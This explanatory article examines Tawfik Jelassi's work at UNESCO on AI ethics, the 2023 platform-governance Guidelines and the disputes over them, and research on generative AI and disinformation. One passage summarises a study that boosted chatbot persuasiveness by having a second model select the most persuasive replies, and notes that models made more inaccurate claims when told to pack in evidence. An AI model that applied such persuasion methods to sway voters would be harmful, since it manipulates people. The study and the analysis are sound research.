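# Tawfik Jelassi on AI ethics, disinformation and the governance of digital platforms at UNESCO

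## Jelassi's career and the powers of his UNESCO office

Tawfik Jelassi is a Tunisian professor of information systems and a former government minister. From 1 July 2021 until early March 2026 he was Assistant Director-General for Communication and Information at UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. In that post he spoke for UNESCO on artificial intelligence, online disinformation and the rules that digital platforms ought to follow. He argued in particular for UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (the Recommendation) and its 2023 Guidelines for the Governance of Digital Platforms (the Guidelines). Neither is legally binding, so the value of his arguments depends largely on what such texts can achieve and how much an official in his position can help them achieve it.

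### From business schools to a ministry

Jelassi earned his doctorate in information systems, the study of how organisations use computers and data, at New York University in 1985. He then spent most of his career teaching managers. He taught technology management at INSEAD, a business school in Fontainebleau, and from 2000 to 2013 he was a professor and dean at the business school of the École des Ponts in Paris. After serving in government, he moved to IMD, a business school in Lausanne, as professor of strategy and technology management. When IMD (2021) announced his move to UNESCO, it listed the telecoms companies Turkcell, Telecom Malaysia and Axiata among the clients he had led courses for. One of his seven books is *Strategies for e-business*, on how firms create value with digital technology.

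Before joining UNESCO, Jelassi taught technology companies and held two posts outside teaching. In February 2011 he became chairman of Tunisiana, a mobile operator that now trades as Ooredoo Tunisia and that IMD described as the country's market leader. From January 2014 to February 2015 he was a minister in the government that managed Tunisia's transition to democracy. His portfolio covered higher education, scientific research, and information and communication technologies.

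This history fits his later views, especially his preference for rules that companies, researchers and campaigners help governments to write. However, it does not prove where those views came from, and it is a poor guide to whether they are right. Neither IMD's notice nor his official biography, the Broadband Commission's *Dr. Tawfik Jelassi*, lists any work in journalism, media law or human rights, although freedom of expression was a central part of the job he was about to take.

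UNESCO announced Jelassi's appointment in spring 2021. Some short biographies date his term from that April, but the Broadband Commission, a UN-backed body that promotes internet access, says it began on 1 July. He succeeded Moez Chakchouk, another Tunisian.

Jelassi left when UNESCO's leadership changed. In November 2025 the member states elected Khaled El-Enany, an Egyptologist and former Egyptian minister, as Director-General, by 172 votes out of 174 according to the Government of Uzbekistan's *Khaled El-Enany elected as the new UNESCO Director-General* (2025). On 30 January 2026 UNESCO announced new senior managers, including Mariya Gabriel, a former Bulgarian foreign minister and European Commissioner. She was to take over Jelassi's post at the beginning of March, according to The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria's Maria Gabriel appointed assistant director-general of Unesco* (2026). The post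 still covered much the same subjects. In June 2026 Gabriel was discussing AI governance with the head of AICTO, an Arab technology organisation that wanted UNESCO as a partner for a summit in Tunisia (AICTO, 2026).

### What an Assistant Director-General can and cannot do

An Assistant Director-General runs one sector of the Secretariat, UNESCO's permanent staff. UNESCO's *Assistant Director-General for Culture (re-advertisement)* (2026), a vacancy notice for a sister post, gives a fair picture of the rank. The holder works under the Director-General's authority, draws up the sector's strategy, carries it out and oversees its management. The contract for that post lasts two years and is renewable, according to the UNESCO circular for the vacancy (2026). The Assistant Director-General for Communication and Information also advises the Director-General and represents UNESCO at international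 forums, according to BTA's *Mariya Gabriel to Serve as Assistant Director-General for Communication and Information at UNESCO*.

That last duty accounts for much of what the public saw of Jelassi. It also makes his personal views harder to identify, because an official who addresses a conference on UNESCO's behalf normally gives the organisation's position.

Jelassi exercised authority that UNESCO's member states had delegated to the Director-General, who had in turn delegated it to him. The member states meet as the General Conference, which approves the organisation's programme and budget. In UNESCO's *Draft Programme and Budget for 2024-2025 (42 C/5)* (2023), the draft resolution for each sector authorises the Director-General, not the head of the sector, to carry out the work, and requests that the Director-General report back.

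He could still run programmes, publish guidance, train people and hold meetings in the fields covered by his sector's draft resolution. These were freedom of expression, the safety of journalists, independent media, public access to information, the preservation of documents, digital policy, and media and information literacy (the skills people need to find, question and judge information). The largest meeting was Internet for Trust, a conference on platform rules that UNESCO held in Paris in February 2023. In a statement that spring, Jelassi put attendance at over 4,000, in person and online. He said governments, companies, researchers and civil society had until then discussed the matter "in separate rooms", and that UNESCO had used its convening power to bring them together.

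In the same statement, Jelassi said that some regulators might want UNESCO's help because they lack the technical capacity to deal with complicated and fast-moving questions. Others lack the authority to summon a platform's representatives, which larger countries and regional organisations may have. UNESCO's guidance is much more useful for the first problem, since a regulator with few specialists can adopt a carefully drafted procedure. It does little for a regulator that a large company feels free to ignore, because the company may ignore the guidance too.

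Nobody at UNESCO can fine a company, order a platform to remove or restore a post, or make a parliament pass a law. National and some regional authorities hold those powers. UNESCO's member states can make binding law through treaties called conventions, such as the 2005 Convention on the Diversity of Cultural Expressions. But a convention binds only the states that join it, and an Assistant Director-General cannot make one on their behalf.

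UNESCO's budget also limits what Jelassi's office can do. The draft budget for 2024–2025 proposed $685.4 million in regular funds over the two years for all UNESCO's work in education, the sciences, culture and communication. Of that, $150.8 million was to come from the United States, which had just rejoined. UNESCO's budget is around 1 per cent of multilateral funding, and it has only 54 offices, according to its *Strategic Results Report, 2024* (2024).

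In the same report, UNESCO acknowledged that for 2020 to 2023, which includes the first half of Jelassi's term, it had no indicators for outcomes, meaning changes in knowledge, behaviour or conditions. It had indicators only for outputs, and their design was inconsistent. One output target for 2024–2025 was a 56 per cent rise in the number of youth organisations, media outlets and platforms benefiting from UNESCO's support. Meeting it would show how many organisations got help, but not whether anyone became better at spotting false stories. UNESCO did gather other material, including evaluations and a survey of member states, and it warned that the effects of such work often take longer than four years to appear. But it could not systematically measure what its programmes had changed, so any strong claim about the success of Jelassi's sector is hard to support or refute.

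### Which sector did what

Jelassi often spoke about AI ethics, but UNESCO's Social and Human Sciences sector, not his department, led the work on the Recommendation. UNESCO's draft programme for 2024–2025 gave that sector the task of helping member states put the Recommendation into practice. It was to rely on the Readiness Assessment, which examines how well prepared a country is for AI, and the Ethical Impact Assessment, which examines what an AI system may do to people.

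The matching passage for Communication and Information does not name the Recommendation. It refers more generally to the "ethical and rights-based development and use of frontier technologies", including AI, and links this to older UNESCO principles for the internet. The sectors' responsibilities overlapped. Jelassi's sector had its own target for helping states with AI policy, and the programme also contained a joint target across sectors for using AI while dealing with its ethical problems. He therefore had good reason to talk about the subject, but the Recommendation he praised was a colleague's work, adopted in his first months in office, and he was not responsible for its drafting.

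Jelassi was much more closely involved in the Guidelines. They concern freedom of expression and access to information, which were both his sector's responsibility. He presented the drafts in public and defended UNESCO's process for producing them.

### The legal status of the two texts

Lawyers use the term "soft law" for international texts that set out what states or companies should do but that no court can enforce. Any effect such a text has is indirect. A ministry may copy its wording into a bill, a regulator may adopt its procedures, or a campaign group may cite it against a government that has departed from it. Who approved the text matters in all these cases, but most in the last, because a government is more easily embarrassed over breaking a commitment than over ignoring advice.

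UNESCO's 193 member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence at their General Conference in November 2021, less than five months after Jelassi arrived. It contains ethical principles for AI and policy advice for governments. States do not ratify a UNESCO recommendation as they would a treaty, and a government that does nothing faces no penalty. The United States, home to many of the largest AI companies, had no part in the vote because it was outside UNESCO in 2021. Its return in 2023 brought the membership to 194.

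The Guidelines describe how governments, platforms and others should handle online content while protecting free expression. UNESCO began consulting on them in September 2022 and published the final version on 6 November 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks digital regulation. *Guidelines for the Governance of Digital Platforms* (2023) states that UNESCO developed the text through consultations that drew more than 10,000 comments, with participants from 134 countries. Use of the text is voluntary, and it "may serve as a resource" for policymakers, regulators, companies and civil society.

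UNESCO documents strongly suggest that the member states never voted on the Guidelines. A 2023 draft names the UNESCO Secretariat, not the states, as the body developing the text. That spring Jelassi said that the Guidelines "have no legal standing" and were neither an international normative framework nor a model law. He added, "We do not intend to create an intergovernmental normative instrument," meaning a text that governments negotiate and adopt. A few months after publication, UNESCO official Oliveira (2024) reported in *First IGF 2024 Open Consultations* that UNESCO had launched the Guidelines at a press conference and had begun putting them into practice.

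In the final text, UNESCO is careful to record what its member states had already approved: a set of internet principles in 2015, the Recommendation in 2021, and in the same year the principles of the Windhoek+30 Declaration, which treats information as a public good and calls for more transparent platforms. It records no such approval for the Guidelines themselves, which also suggests that there was none. The publication carries a notice that its opinions are those of its authors and do not commit the organisation, but this is weak evidence because UNESCO prints such notices routinely.

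In the summary of its draft programme for 2024–2025, UNESCO promised to help stakeholders put the Guidelines into practice, so the states that considered the budget knew of the plan. But the draft resolution for Jelassi's sector, the part they were to decide on, does not mention the Guidelines, and paying for work on a text is not the same as adopting it. Nothing suggests that the states adopted the Guidelines as they adopted the Recommendation. This conclusion rests on the absence of evidence for adoption, however, and only the full records of the General Conference and of the Executive Board, the smaller body of states that meets between its sessions, could rule out a decision that took note of the Guidelines.

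UNESCO could answer that it still had a mandate, because its member states had endorsed the Windhoek+30 principles and the Guidelines fill in the detail. *The final text of UNESCO's Guidelines* (2023), an assessment by Global Partners Digital, a group that works on human rights online, reports that UNESCO also maintained that many states had asked for guidance on platform regulation. This argument has some merit, but the states are on record as agreeing only that platforms should be transparent, not on how a regulator should supervise them.

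Before the February conference, the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 (2023) complained that UNESCO had not made clear what sort of document it was writing or whether member states would have to endorse it. It also maintained that UNESCO had no mandate to adopt soft law of this kind. Jelassi answered part of the complaint that spring by saying that the guidelines had no legal force, but he did not resolve the rest. Critics worried less about the text's formal status than about the possibility that a government seeking tighter control of online speech could cite a UN agency's guidelines, whether or not any state had voted for them.

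## Platform governance and the dispute over the 2023 Guidelines

Jelassi gave his fullest case for the Guidelines in a spring 2025 interview with VUB, a university in Brussels. Set out as premises, it goes like this:

1. A person's liberty ends where harm to others begins, so freedom of expression does not cover harmful content.
2. Digital platforms have spread content that did grave harm, as in Myanmar.
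3. Many states have no rules for platforms, or have rules but cannot get the big companies to engage with them.
4. A global body should therefore bring governments, companies and others together around common principles, and UNESCO can be that body.

When the interviewer raised Elon Musk's view that moderating content infringes free speech, Jelassi replied that we do not hand every citizen a machine gun in the name of freedom. The comparison is weaker than it looks because banning harmful posts, unlike banning machine guns, requires someone to decide what a post means and what it is likely to cause. That person may work for the government the post criticises.

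On Myanmar, Jelassi said that a platform had fuelled genocide by letting hate speech spread unchecked, and that "Hundreds of thousands of lives were lost." That number is far too high. In 2018, the UN's fact-finding mission on Myanmar considered an estimate of up to 10,000 deaths conservative. Around 725,000 Rohingya, members of a mostly Muslim minority, had by then fled to Bangladesh, and Jelassi may have confused the dead with the displaced. His claim about the platform has better support. UN experts concluded that Facebook had played a "determining role" in the genocide, according to Hendrix (2022), in *Rohingya Refugees Seek Reparations from Facebook*, and the company's own investigation also found fault with its practices.

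Some states cannot get platforms to engage with them. Jelassi said the companies often tell these states that there are 200 countries in the world and that nobody can comply with every set of rules. He named no company, but a small market has little to bargain with. His conclusion about UNESCO also assumes that companies which ignore one small regulator will talk to a dozen acting together, an approach regulators have since tried.

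### Duties of states, platforms and regulators

Nearly all of the Guidelines' 148 paragraphs depend on a rule in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty that most states have joined. Under Article 19(3), a state may limit expression only if the limit is set out in law, serves an aim the treaty lists (such as protecting national security, public health or other people's rights and reputations), and is necessary and proportionate to that aim. Lawyers call this the three-part test. Article 20 also requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence.

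UNESCO addresses governments first in the Guidelines. Under paragraph 28, they should disclose the type, number and legal basis of the takedown requests they send to platforms, discourage their own officials from spreading disinformation, and ensure that regulators are independent and adequately funded. Under paragraph 29, they should not shut down the internet, require platforms to monitor everything users post, or prosecute a platform's staff over moderation decisions.

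Paragraph 30 contains five principles for platforms. Platforms should assess how their services affect human rights and reduce the risks they find. They should follow human rights standards in product design, moderation (removing, labelling or limiting posts) and curation (ranking and recommending posts). They should be open about how these systems work, give users information they can understand in their own language, and answer for their decisions, including by offering an appeal.

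Paragraph 45 of the Guidelines describes three ways to supervise platforms. Under self-regulation, an industry body or another non-state organisation supervises them. Under co-regulation, companies share the work with public authorities, and a code of conduct may acquire legal force. Under statutory regulation, an independent regulator makes the final decisions. UNESCO leaves the choice to each country, but paragraph 60 sets conditions for statutory regulation. States should consider it only where the regulator decides independently, and the regulator should examine a platform's systems and processes instead of ruling on individual posts. For example, it might fine a company for having no working appeals process, but not for leaving up a particular post that mocks the president.

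Under paragraph 62, any decision on whether a particular post is legal should follow due process and be open to review by an independent court. This protects speech less than a rule that only courts may decide, because an agency could order a removal first and leave the author to challenge it afterwards.

Paragraphs 68 to 73 describe the regulator. It should answer mainly to the legislature, appoint its members on merit through an open process, and have funding that the government cannot vary at will. For a reasonable period after leaving, its members should not work for companies they regulated. The regulator may require reports from platforms and take action against those that break their own policies, a power that critics tried hard to remove.

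### An invented case: the video before the election

Suppose a video spreads on a large platform ten days before a presidential election. It appears to show the governing party's candidate accepting a bag of cash. The communications ministry says the video is AI-generated and orders the platform to delete it within six hours.

Under the Guidelines, the ministry would have to disclose its request and the law behind it, and be able to show that the request passes the three-part test. The request may aim to protect a candidate's reputation, but not to spare the government embarrassment. Necessity is harder to show. If the video is fake, a prominent label and a link to the candidate's denial may be enough. If it is genuine, deleting it would hide something that voters have good reason to know. Six hours may well be too short to find out whether the video is genuine, and the ministry is not a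 reliable source on that question because the candidate is from its own side.

UNESCO expects the platform to have assessed the risks before a major national election and set up a channel for concerns from election officials and voters. Paragraph 100 lists several responses to content that human rights law allows states to restrict: adding reliable information, indicating doubts about the content's origin, recommending it less, cutting off its advertising income, or deleting it. A footnote makes deletion the last resort. If the platform labels, limits or deletes the video, it should tell the person who posted it why and offer an appeal.

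Under paragraph 115, platforms should label "content generated exclusively by machines". A real recording with a cloned voice seems to fall outside that wording, because a person filmed part of it. The clause also appears in a list of what platforms should publish about their advertising, so it may not cover ordinary posts. It also provides no way to settle a dispute in which a candidate calls a video fake and the person who posted it insists that it is real.

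The regulator should not decide whether the video is lawful. It can check whether the platform assessed the risks and whether its appeals process works. But if the platform's own terms forbid deceptive AI content, the regulator could threaten to punish it for not enforcing them, and so get the video deleted without any court finding it illegal. Paragraph 62 also sets no deadline for courts, and a judgment three weeks later would be useless to voters. In a country with quick courts and an independent regulator, the Guidelines would give the platform good grounds for refusing the ministry's order. Elsewhere, the platform could cite the Guidelines, but the ministry might block the service anyway.

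### False speech and the three-part test

In the VUB interview, Jelassi said that freedom of expression does not mean freedom to spread misinformation or disinformation. Both are false, but only disinformation is meant to deceive. International law gives both more protection than his statement suggests. More than two years before the interview, ARTICLE 19 (2022) had told UNESCO that neither is illegal in itself and that states cannot restrict content merely because it is false.

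A man who wrongly tells his neighbours that the polls close at six has spread misinformation. Silencing him might serve the permitted aim of protecting other people's right to vote, but it would fail on necessity because a correction would be enough. A narrowly drawn law against networks that knowingly send the same false message to thousands of opposition voters could pass the test, because the message interferes with those voters' right to vote.

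Jelassi named misinformation without limiting it to false content that does serious damage. He could answer that he meant only such content, because his first premise was about harm, and this would resolve most of the conflict. But his main example, Myanmar, does not supply that limit. The central wrong there was incitement to hatred, which Article 20 already requires states to prohibit, whether or not the statements are true.

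In a 2023 Euronews opinion article, *Each time an algorithm favours misleading content it breaches your right*, Jelassi argued that critics who equate regulation with censorship forget that Article 19 also protects the right to seek and receive information. In his view, an algorithm breaches that right whenever it promotes misleading or hateful content to increase engagement. This is legally doubtful, because the treaty binds states, not companies, and the right to receive ideas extends to mistaken ones. The organisation ARTICLE 19 had also objected when an early draft of the Guidelines appeared to set the right to speak against the right to information, since in human rights law each supports the other.

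Jelassi's argument works better as a guide to policy. His complaint is about curation, and a platform can stop recommending a misleading post without deleting it, which restricts its author much less. The Guidelines are also worded more carefully than his argument on what a state may restrict. Their standard phrase is content that "could be permissibly restricted under international human rights law", which refers to the three-part test. UNESCO settled on that wording only after several drafts.

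### From "regulating" to "governance"

When consultations began in September 2022, UNESCO was planning what ARTICLE 19 called a "model regulatory framework" for digital platforms that December. UNESCO said another early draft, whose title began "Guidance for regulating digital platforms", was meant for states and others "considering how to regulate online content".

The second draft, UNESCO's *Guidelines for regulating digital platforms*, was ready for the Paris conference in February 2023 and was based on co-regulation. Besides illegal material, it covered anything that "risks significant harm to democracy" or to human rights. ARTICLE 19 (2023) pointed out that this second category included hate speech, disinformation and misinformation, none of which has a clear legal definition. A government could have used the phrase against its critics by calling them a danger to democracy.

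By the third draft, the title of UNESCO's guidelines referred first to safeguarding free expression and then to "guidelines for a multistakeholder approach in the context of regulating digital platforms", as the Latin American digital rights group Derechos Digitales (2023) recorded in its comments that June. "Multistakeholder" means that companies, civil society, researchers and media help governments make the rules. In the title of the final version, published that November, UNESCO replaced "regulating" with "governance".

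Global Partners Digital considered this more than a change of wording, because UNESCO had given up an exclusively regulatory approach and now let countries combine self-regulation, co-regulation and statute to suit their circumstances. The group also welcomed the fuller account of states' duties, which the first draft had lacked. Some of the new text is close to what critics had asked for. ARTICLE 19 had proposed social media councils, independent bodies modelled on press councils, as an alternative to a state regulator, and paragraph 45 now lists them as a form of self-regulation. ARTICLE 19 was still asking for explicit protection of encryption in July 2023, and in the final text UNESCO says that states should not weaken encryption when they decide which platforms to regulate.

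### What the critics did not get

ARTICLE 19 won much less on the question of UNESCO's mandate. It had argued in 2022 that a model regulatory framework required a decision by the General Conference, and that UNESCO's general task of promoting the free flow of ideas was not a sufficient basis. UNESCO changed the framework's title. Jelassi returned to the question of the mandate at a UN meeting in July 2025, where he said that people asked "all the time" whether platforms were part of it, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Towards a Resilient Information Ecosystem* (2025). He answered that UNESCO's founders had given it the mission of building peace in people's minds, and that online hatred and falsehood work against peace. This explains why UNESCO is interested in the subject, but not why its staff may issue advice on regulation without a vote.

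ARTICLE 19 also objected twice in 2023 to letting regulators punish platforms for breaking their own policies. Those policies often forbid lawful speech, which a regulator can then suppress by enforcing them. UNESCO kept this power in paragraph 73 of the final text. The provision is probably the text's most serious flaw, because it undercuts the rule that regulators should leave individual posts alone.

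Some forty Asia-Pacific groups made a more basic complaint in a joint letter of 31 May 2023, Manushya Foundation's *UNESCO Guidelines for Regulating Digital Platforms* (2023). They warned that governments would use the Guidelines to justify more regulation instead of better regulation, and wrote that their countries' regulators lacked independence, capacity and any commitment to human rights. They also feared that companies, which were "already caving" to governments, would have a new excuse to comply. Jelassi's complaint was nearly the opposite, that platforms do not engage. Both can be true, since a company may ignore a regulator's questions about its systems and still delete posts when a ministry demands it. But measures that push companies to engage with regulators can also make them more likely to give in to such demands.

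A month later, the Southeast Asian Collaborative Policy Network's *UNESCO proposal hurts democracy and the internet by encouraging administrative online censorship* (2023) gave examples of such censorship. The network's 14 member groups used the term to mean that an executive body, not a court, decides what people may post. They cited a South Korean commission that had blocked a website with information on medicinal abortion, and laws in Viet Nam, Indonesia and Thailand that penalise platforms for missing takedown deadlines, which are sometimes only a few hours. They also reported UNESCO's argument that the text did not encourage such censorship and only set safeguards for countries that wanted it, but replied that the safeguards were "non-existent".

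That was an overstatement even then, since the February draft already called for independent regulators and judicial review. The final text goes further by making independence a condition of statutory regulation. However, UNESCO did not require a court's approval before content is removed. It also kept a reference to its experience with broadcasting rules, which the network had wanted deleted because broadcast regulators have often censored lawful content. And because the text is voluntary, a government can easily quote the paragraph that permits a regulator and leave out the one that requires its independence.

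The joint letter asked for a pause and an independent assessment of the Guidelines' effect on human rights. UNESCO published the Guidelines in November, about two months later than Jelassi had announced. In spring 2023 he had said that countries must adapt the text to their own situations in "full conformity" with human rights law. In his Euronews article he conceded that some of the laws then under way in at least 55 countries risked infringing free expression, which he saw as a reason for global guidance. Neither statement addresses the Asian groups' fear of what their governments would do with the Guidelines.

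The complaint about consultation has held up less well. Access Now's *UNESCO's guidelines for governing digital platforms* (2023) criticised UNESCO for not revealing where its 10,000 comments had come from or whom they represented. The digital rights group published a correction and an apology on 19 December 2023. UNESCO had disclosed data on all three rounds of consultation, and had used the last one to reach regions and groups that had taken little part before. Access Now still wanted longer consultations and a proper glossary of key terms. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI's Comments on UNESCO's Guidelines for Regulating Digital Platforms* (2023) noted that several digital rights groups felt UNESCO had welcomed their input without taking it seriously.

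### Uptake since 2023

Jelassi told VUB in spring 2025 that several countries, particularly in the Global South, were implementing the Guidelines. That July he said UNESCO was "about to start pilot implementations". He may have meant informal use in the spring and organised trials in July, but he named no country either time.

Associations of regulators have done more visible work. At a conference in Dubrovnik in 2024, they launched the Global Forum of Networks, which now links seven regional and other networks. The French-speaking and African networks then met Meta, X, TikTok and Google in Abidjan and obtained commitments on moderation, transparency and support for local languages, according to Digital Watch. This is the best evidence for Jelassi's belief in bringing parties together, because regulators who might struggle to get a reply on their own met four of the largest platforms. The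 French-speaking network planned further meetings to check whether the companies were keeping their commitments.

In February 2026, weeks before Jelassi left UNESCO, regulators met again in Pretoria. ICASA, the South African communications regulator, said in its announcement *South Africa to host one of the world's largest gatherings* that the organisers expected participants from over 50 countries. In the same announcement, Jelassi said the meeting's action plan would help to "reduce the real-world impact of platform non-responsiveness".

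The outcome, *Pretoria's Proposition for Action on Digital Platform Governance* (2026), is a pledge by regulators to advance the Guidelines' principles. It lists 28 possible actions, including coordinated cross-border investigations and mandatory reports from platforms about systemic risks. None is binding, and each regulator can choose those that suit its powers and circumstances. The participants acknowledged that progress was uneven, with transparency and appeals working well in some markets and hardly at all in others. AMA, the Albanian media regulator, described the result as a declaration with "concrete commitments", an overstatement given that the actions are optional.

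There is little evidence that the Guidelines are being used within countries. In South Africa, four regulators have formed a joint forum, and UNESCO supports a coalition of 11 civil society groups and media associations that works against harmful content online. Both may prove useful, but neither is a law or a regulatory decision based on the Guidelines.

The clearest and most disputed regional offshoot is a guideline on platform regulation that came out of consultations with UNESCO. The digital ministers of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, endorsed it in January 2026. Open Net's *UNESCO-ASEAN platform regulation guideline at Johannesburg* (2026) reports that civil society in the region saw only a set of slides before the endorsement, not the text. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Recommendations on the Proposed ASEAN Guidelines* had asked ASEAN to publish the full draft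 and extend the review.

Open Net, a Korean group that had opposed UNESCO's project from early on, objects to two recommendations. One encourages states to make platforms remove content in "agreed-upon illegal categories" within a set time. Open Net could not tell which categories these were, and it warned that governments in the region have used "terrorism" as a pretext for removing dissidents' posts. The other would let regulators request data from platforms for a legitimate and proportionate purpose, but without a judge's warrant. The wording echoes the three-part test, but government officials would apply it. The Asian groups had predicted something close to this in 2023. Open Net's objections do not show that any government has yet used the guideline to silence someone, and the group sees "significant virtues" in other parts of it.

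The United States, home to Meta, Google and X, is leaving UNESCO, which was supposed to bring these companies and the world's governments together. It gave notice on 22 July 2025 and remains a full member until its withdrawal takes effect on 31 December 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. again withdraws from UNESCO, citing anti-Israel bias and "woke" causes* (2025). Audrey Azoulay, then Director-General, said she deeply regretted the decision, according to UN News' *UN laments US withdrawal from its educational and cultural agency* (2025). The Guidelines are not binding, so their legal status stays the same, and American companies can still attend UNESCO's meetings. But UNESCO's draft budget for 2024–2025 relied on the United States for about 22 per cent of regular funds, and UNESCO needs money to persuade regulators and platforms to use the voluntary Guidelines.

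## Generative AI, disinformation and media literacy

Jelassi wanted rules for platforms because he thought disinformation was exceptionally dangerous, and he believed that generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video on request, was making it worse. In a 2024 interview for the G20, *UNESCO offers recommendations for regulation and national policies on AI*, he said that AI was helping to spread deepfakes, which are realistic fabricated images, video or sound. In spring 2025 he told VUB that people could use AI to mass-produce disinformation, and he called disinformation the greatest risk in the world. He repeated this in Brazil that year, telling a news agency that disinformation was the number one risk "today and over the coming years", according to the Brazilian journalist Souza.

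### The "number one" global risk

The ranking comes from the World Economic Forum, which asks experts, policymakers and business leaders which risks worry them most. Over 900 responded for the 2025 report, according to IISD's *Environmental Risks Dominate Ten-Year Horizon*. The Forum ranks risks separately for the current year, the next two years and the next ten. Misinformation and disinformation, which it treats as a single risk, came first in only one of the three rankings.

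| Period | Rank in the 2025 report | Rank in the 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Current year | 4th (armed conflict came first) | 5th (geoeconomic confrontation came first) |
| Next two years | 1st | 2nd (geoeconomic confrontation came first) |
| Next ten years | 5th (extreme weather came first) | 4th (extreme weather came first) |

Jelassi was therefore right about the next two years but wrong about "today". For 2025, nearly a quarter of respondents chose armed conflict, according to the summary of the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2025*. He also told VUB that disinformation ranked above climate change, which was not true in the ten-year ranking. In the Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, published in January 2026, disinformation no longer ranked first over any period.

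Even a first place would prove less than Jelassi suggested. For its current-year ranking, the World Economic Forum asks each respondent to pick the one risk out of 33 that seems most likely to cause a global crisis that year, then ranks the risks by the number of picks. Only 7 per cent picked misinformation and disinformation for 2026. The ranking is decent evidence of what worries influential people, but it does not measure how many people believe false stories or what harm follows. The fall from first to second over two years also does not mean that the problem has shrunk. Respondents had become more worried about trade wars and sanctions, and moved geoeconomic confrontation up eight places.

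### Does AI learn "without human intervention"?

When VUB asked what set AI apart from earlier technologies, Jelassi mentioned its power but said the crucial difference was that the machine learns "without human intervention". He said humans were still in control of older technologies.

Nobody writes rules for which word a language model uses next. The model learns patterns from enormous amounts of text, and its makers cannot fully explain the result. But people choose the text, the goal of the training and the instructions the model gets afterwards, and these choices matter a great deal for disinformation.

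In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how much talking to a chatbot changes people's political views. They had 76,977 adults in the UK each discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, and recorded their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after. To make some models more persuasive, they trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change a person's mind. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive.

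This method increased the opinion shift produced by a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model. The software learned which replies were effective without people specifying them, as Jelassi would expect, but people had chosen persuasion as its goal. His worry about cheap mass production is therefore better supported than his explanation of it, since a propagandist with a modest budget could use the same method.

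Models told to give plenty of facts and evidence were 27 per cent more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as they could, but they were also less accurate. Under the first instruction, 62 per cent of the claims made by a 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, against 78 per cent under other instructions. Telling one model to use invented information did not make it more persuasive, so the errors were probably a by-product of making so many claims.

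This complicates the distinction between misinformation and disinformation, which Jelassi also drew in the G20 interview. A campaigner who asks a chatbot for persuasive facts may get many falsehoods without intending to deceive anyone, and these count as misinformation even if they reach thousands of voters.

### How persuasive AI is, and for how long

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared the persuasiveness of AI and skilled people in four experiments with 6,923 participants. The strongest opponents were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did.

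Speed and length explain most of this lead. The debaters took about a minute and a half to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced nearly 300 words almost instantly. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Jelassi's emphasis on volume is therefore well founded, even for a conversation with a single voter.

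The participants were also poor at noticing errors. Their sense of whether their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate.

However, most of the effect wore off. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The participants had also volunteered for paid studies in which a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A campaign would struggle to get that much attention from ordinary voters, although a small lasting shift could still decide a close election.

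### What happened in elections

In 2024, at a G20 event in São Paulo, Jelassi noted that some 2.6 billion people would go to the polls that year. He feared that false information would sway some of them and keep others from voting, and he called the elections a global test for democracy, according to O Mundo Diplomático's *Evento do G20 em São Paulo propõe ações de combate à desinformação* (2024). Researchers have since found a fair amount of AI content circulating around elections, but little sign so far that deceptive fakes reach many voters.

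For *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025) collected 187,778 posts from X, Bluesky and Reddit in the six days around the vote in April 2025. Their detector flagged 5.9 per cent of the images as AI-made, but it missed about a fifth of the fakes in a smaller sample, so the true share is probably somewhat higher. About half of the flagged images were harmless or unrelated to politics, and politically harmful ones drew only 0.1 per cent of all views on X. Realistic imitations of news images were fairly rare but drew more views than most other political fakes. This is more worrying, because one convincing picture the day before a vote could do more damage than many crude ones.

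*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) examined the websites, X posts and emails of 12,977 candidates for office in the United States between 2023 and 2025. The amount of AI content it detected rose significantly over the period. Challengers produced more of it than incumbents, and campaigns often did not disclose their use of AI. Most of the relevant state laws cover only "materially deceptive" content, and a page about road repairs is not deceptive just because a chatbot wrote it. The rise therefore fits Jelassi's prediction of mass production, but it does not measure disinformation.

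Jelassi's own example was Romania, where he told VUB that the "Supreme Court" had annulled the presidential election because somebody had illegally used digital platforms to sway undecided voters. It was actually the Constitutional Court that annulled the election, on 6 December 2024, two days before the run-off. The judges found that aggressive promotion on social media had misled voters and given one candidate an unfair advantage, in breach of electoral law. They also found that this candidate had not declared the campaign's real funding.

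The judges mentioned AI along with other digital technologies, but they did not identify an AI-generated video or text that had changed the result. They were concerned with how the campaign had exploited the platforms' algorithms to promote its candidate. Jelassi brought up Romania in answer to a question about AI, but the case supports his argument that platforms need rules much more than his argument about generative AI.

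### Can AI check facts?

VUB also asked Jelassi whether such a powerful technology could be used to check facts. He was sceptical. He said an algorithm has built-in biases, and nobody knows what they are because it is a "black box". He did not think a fair, self-regulating information system would be possible until that changed.

Some of the evidence supports Jelassi. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models thousands of claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had already rated on a six-point scale. Without help, standard models scored only about 0.1 to 0.3 on a measure from 0 to 1 that counted both wrong labels and missed ones. Searching the web improved the results moderately, but the sources the models cited leaned strongly liberal, which is the kind of bias he had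 in mind.

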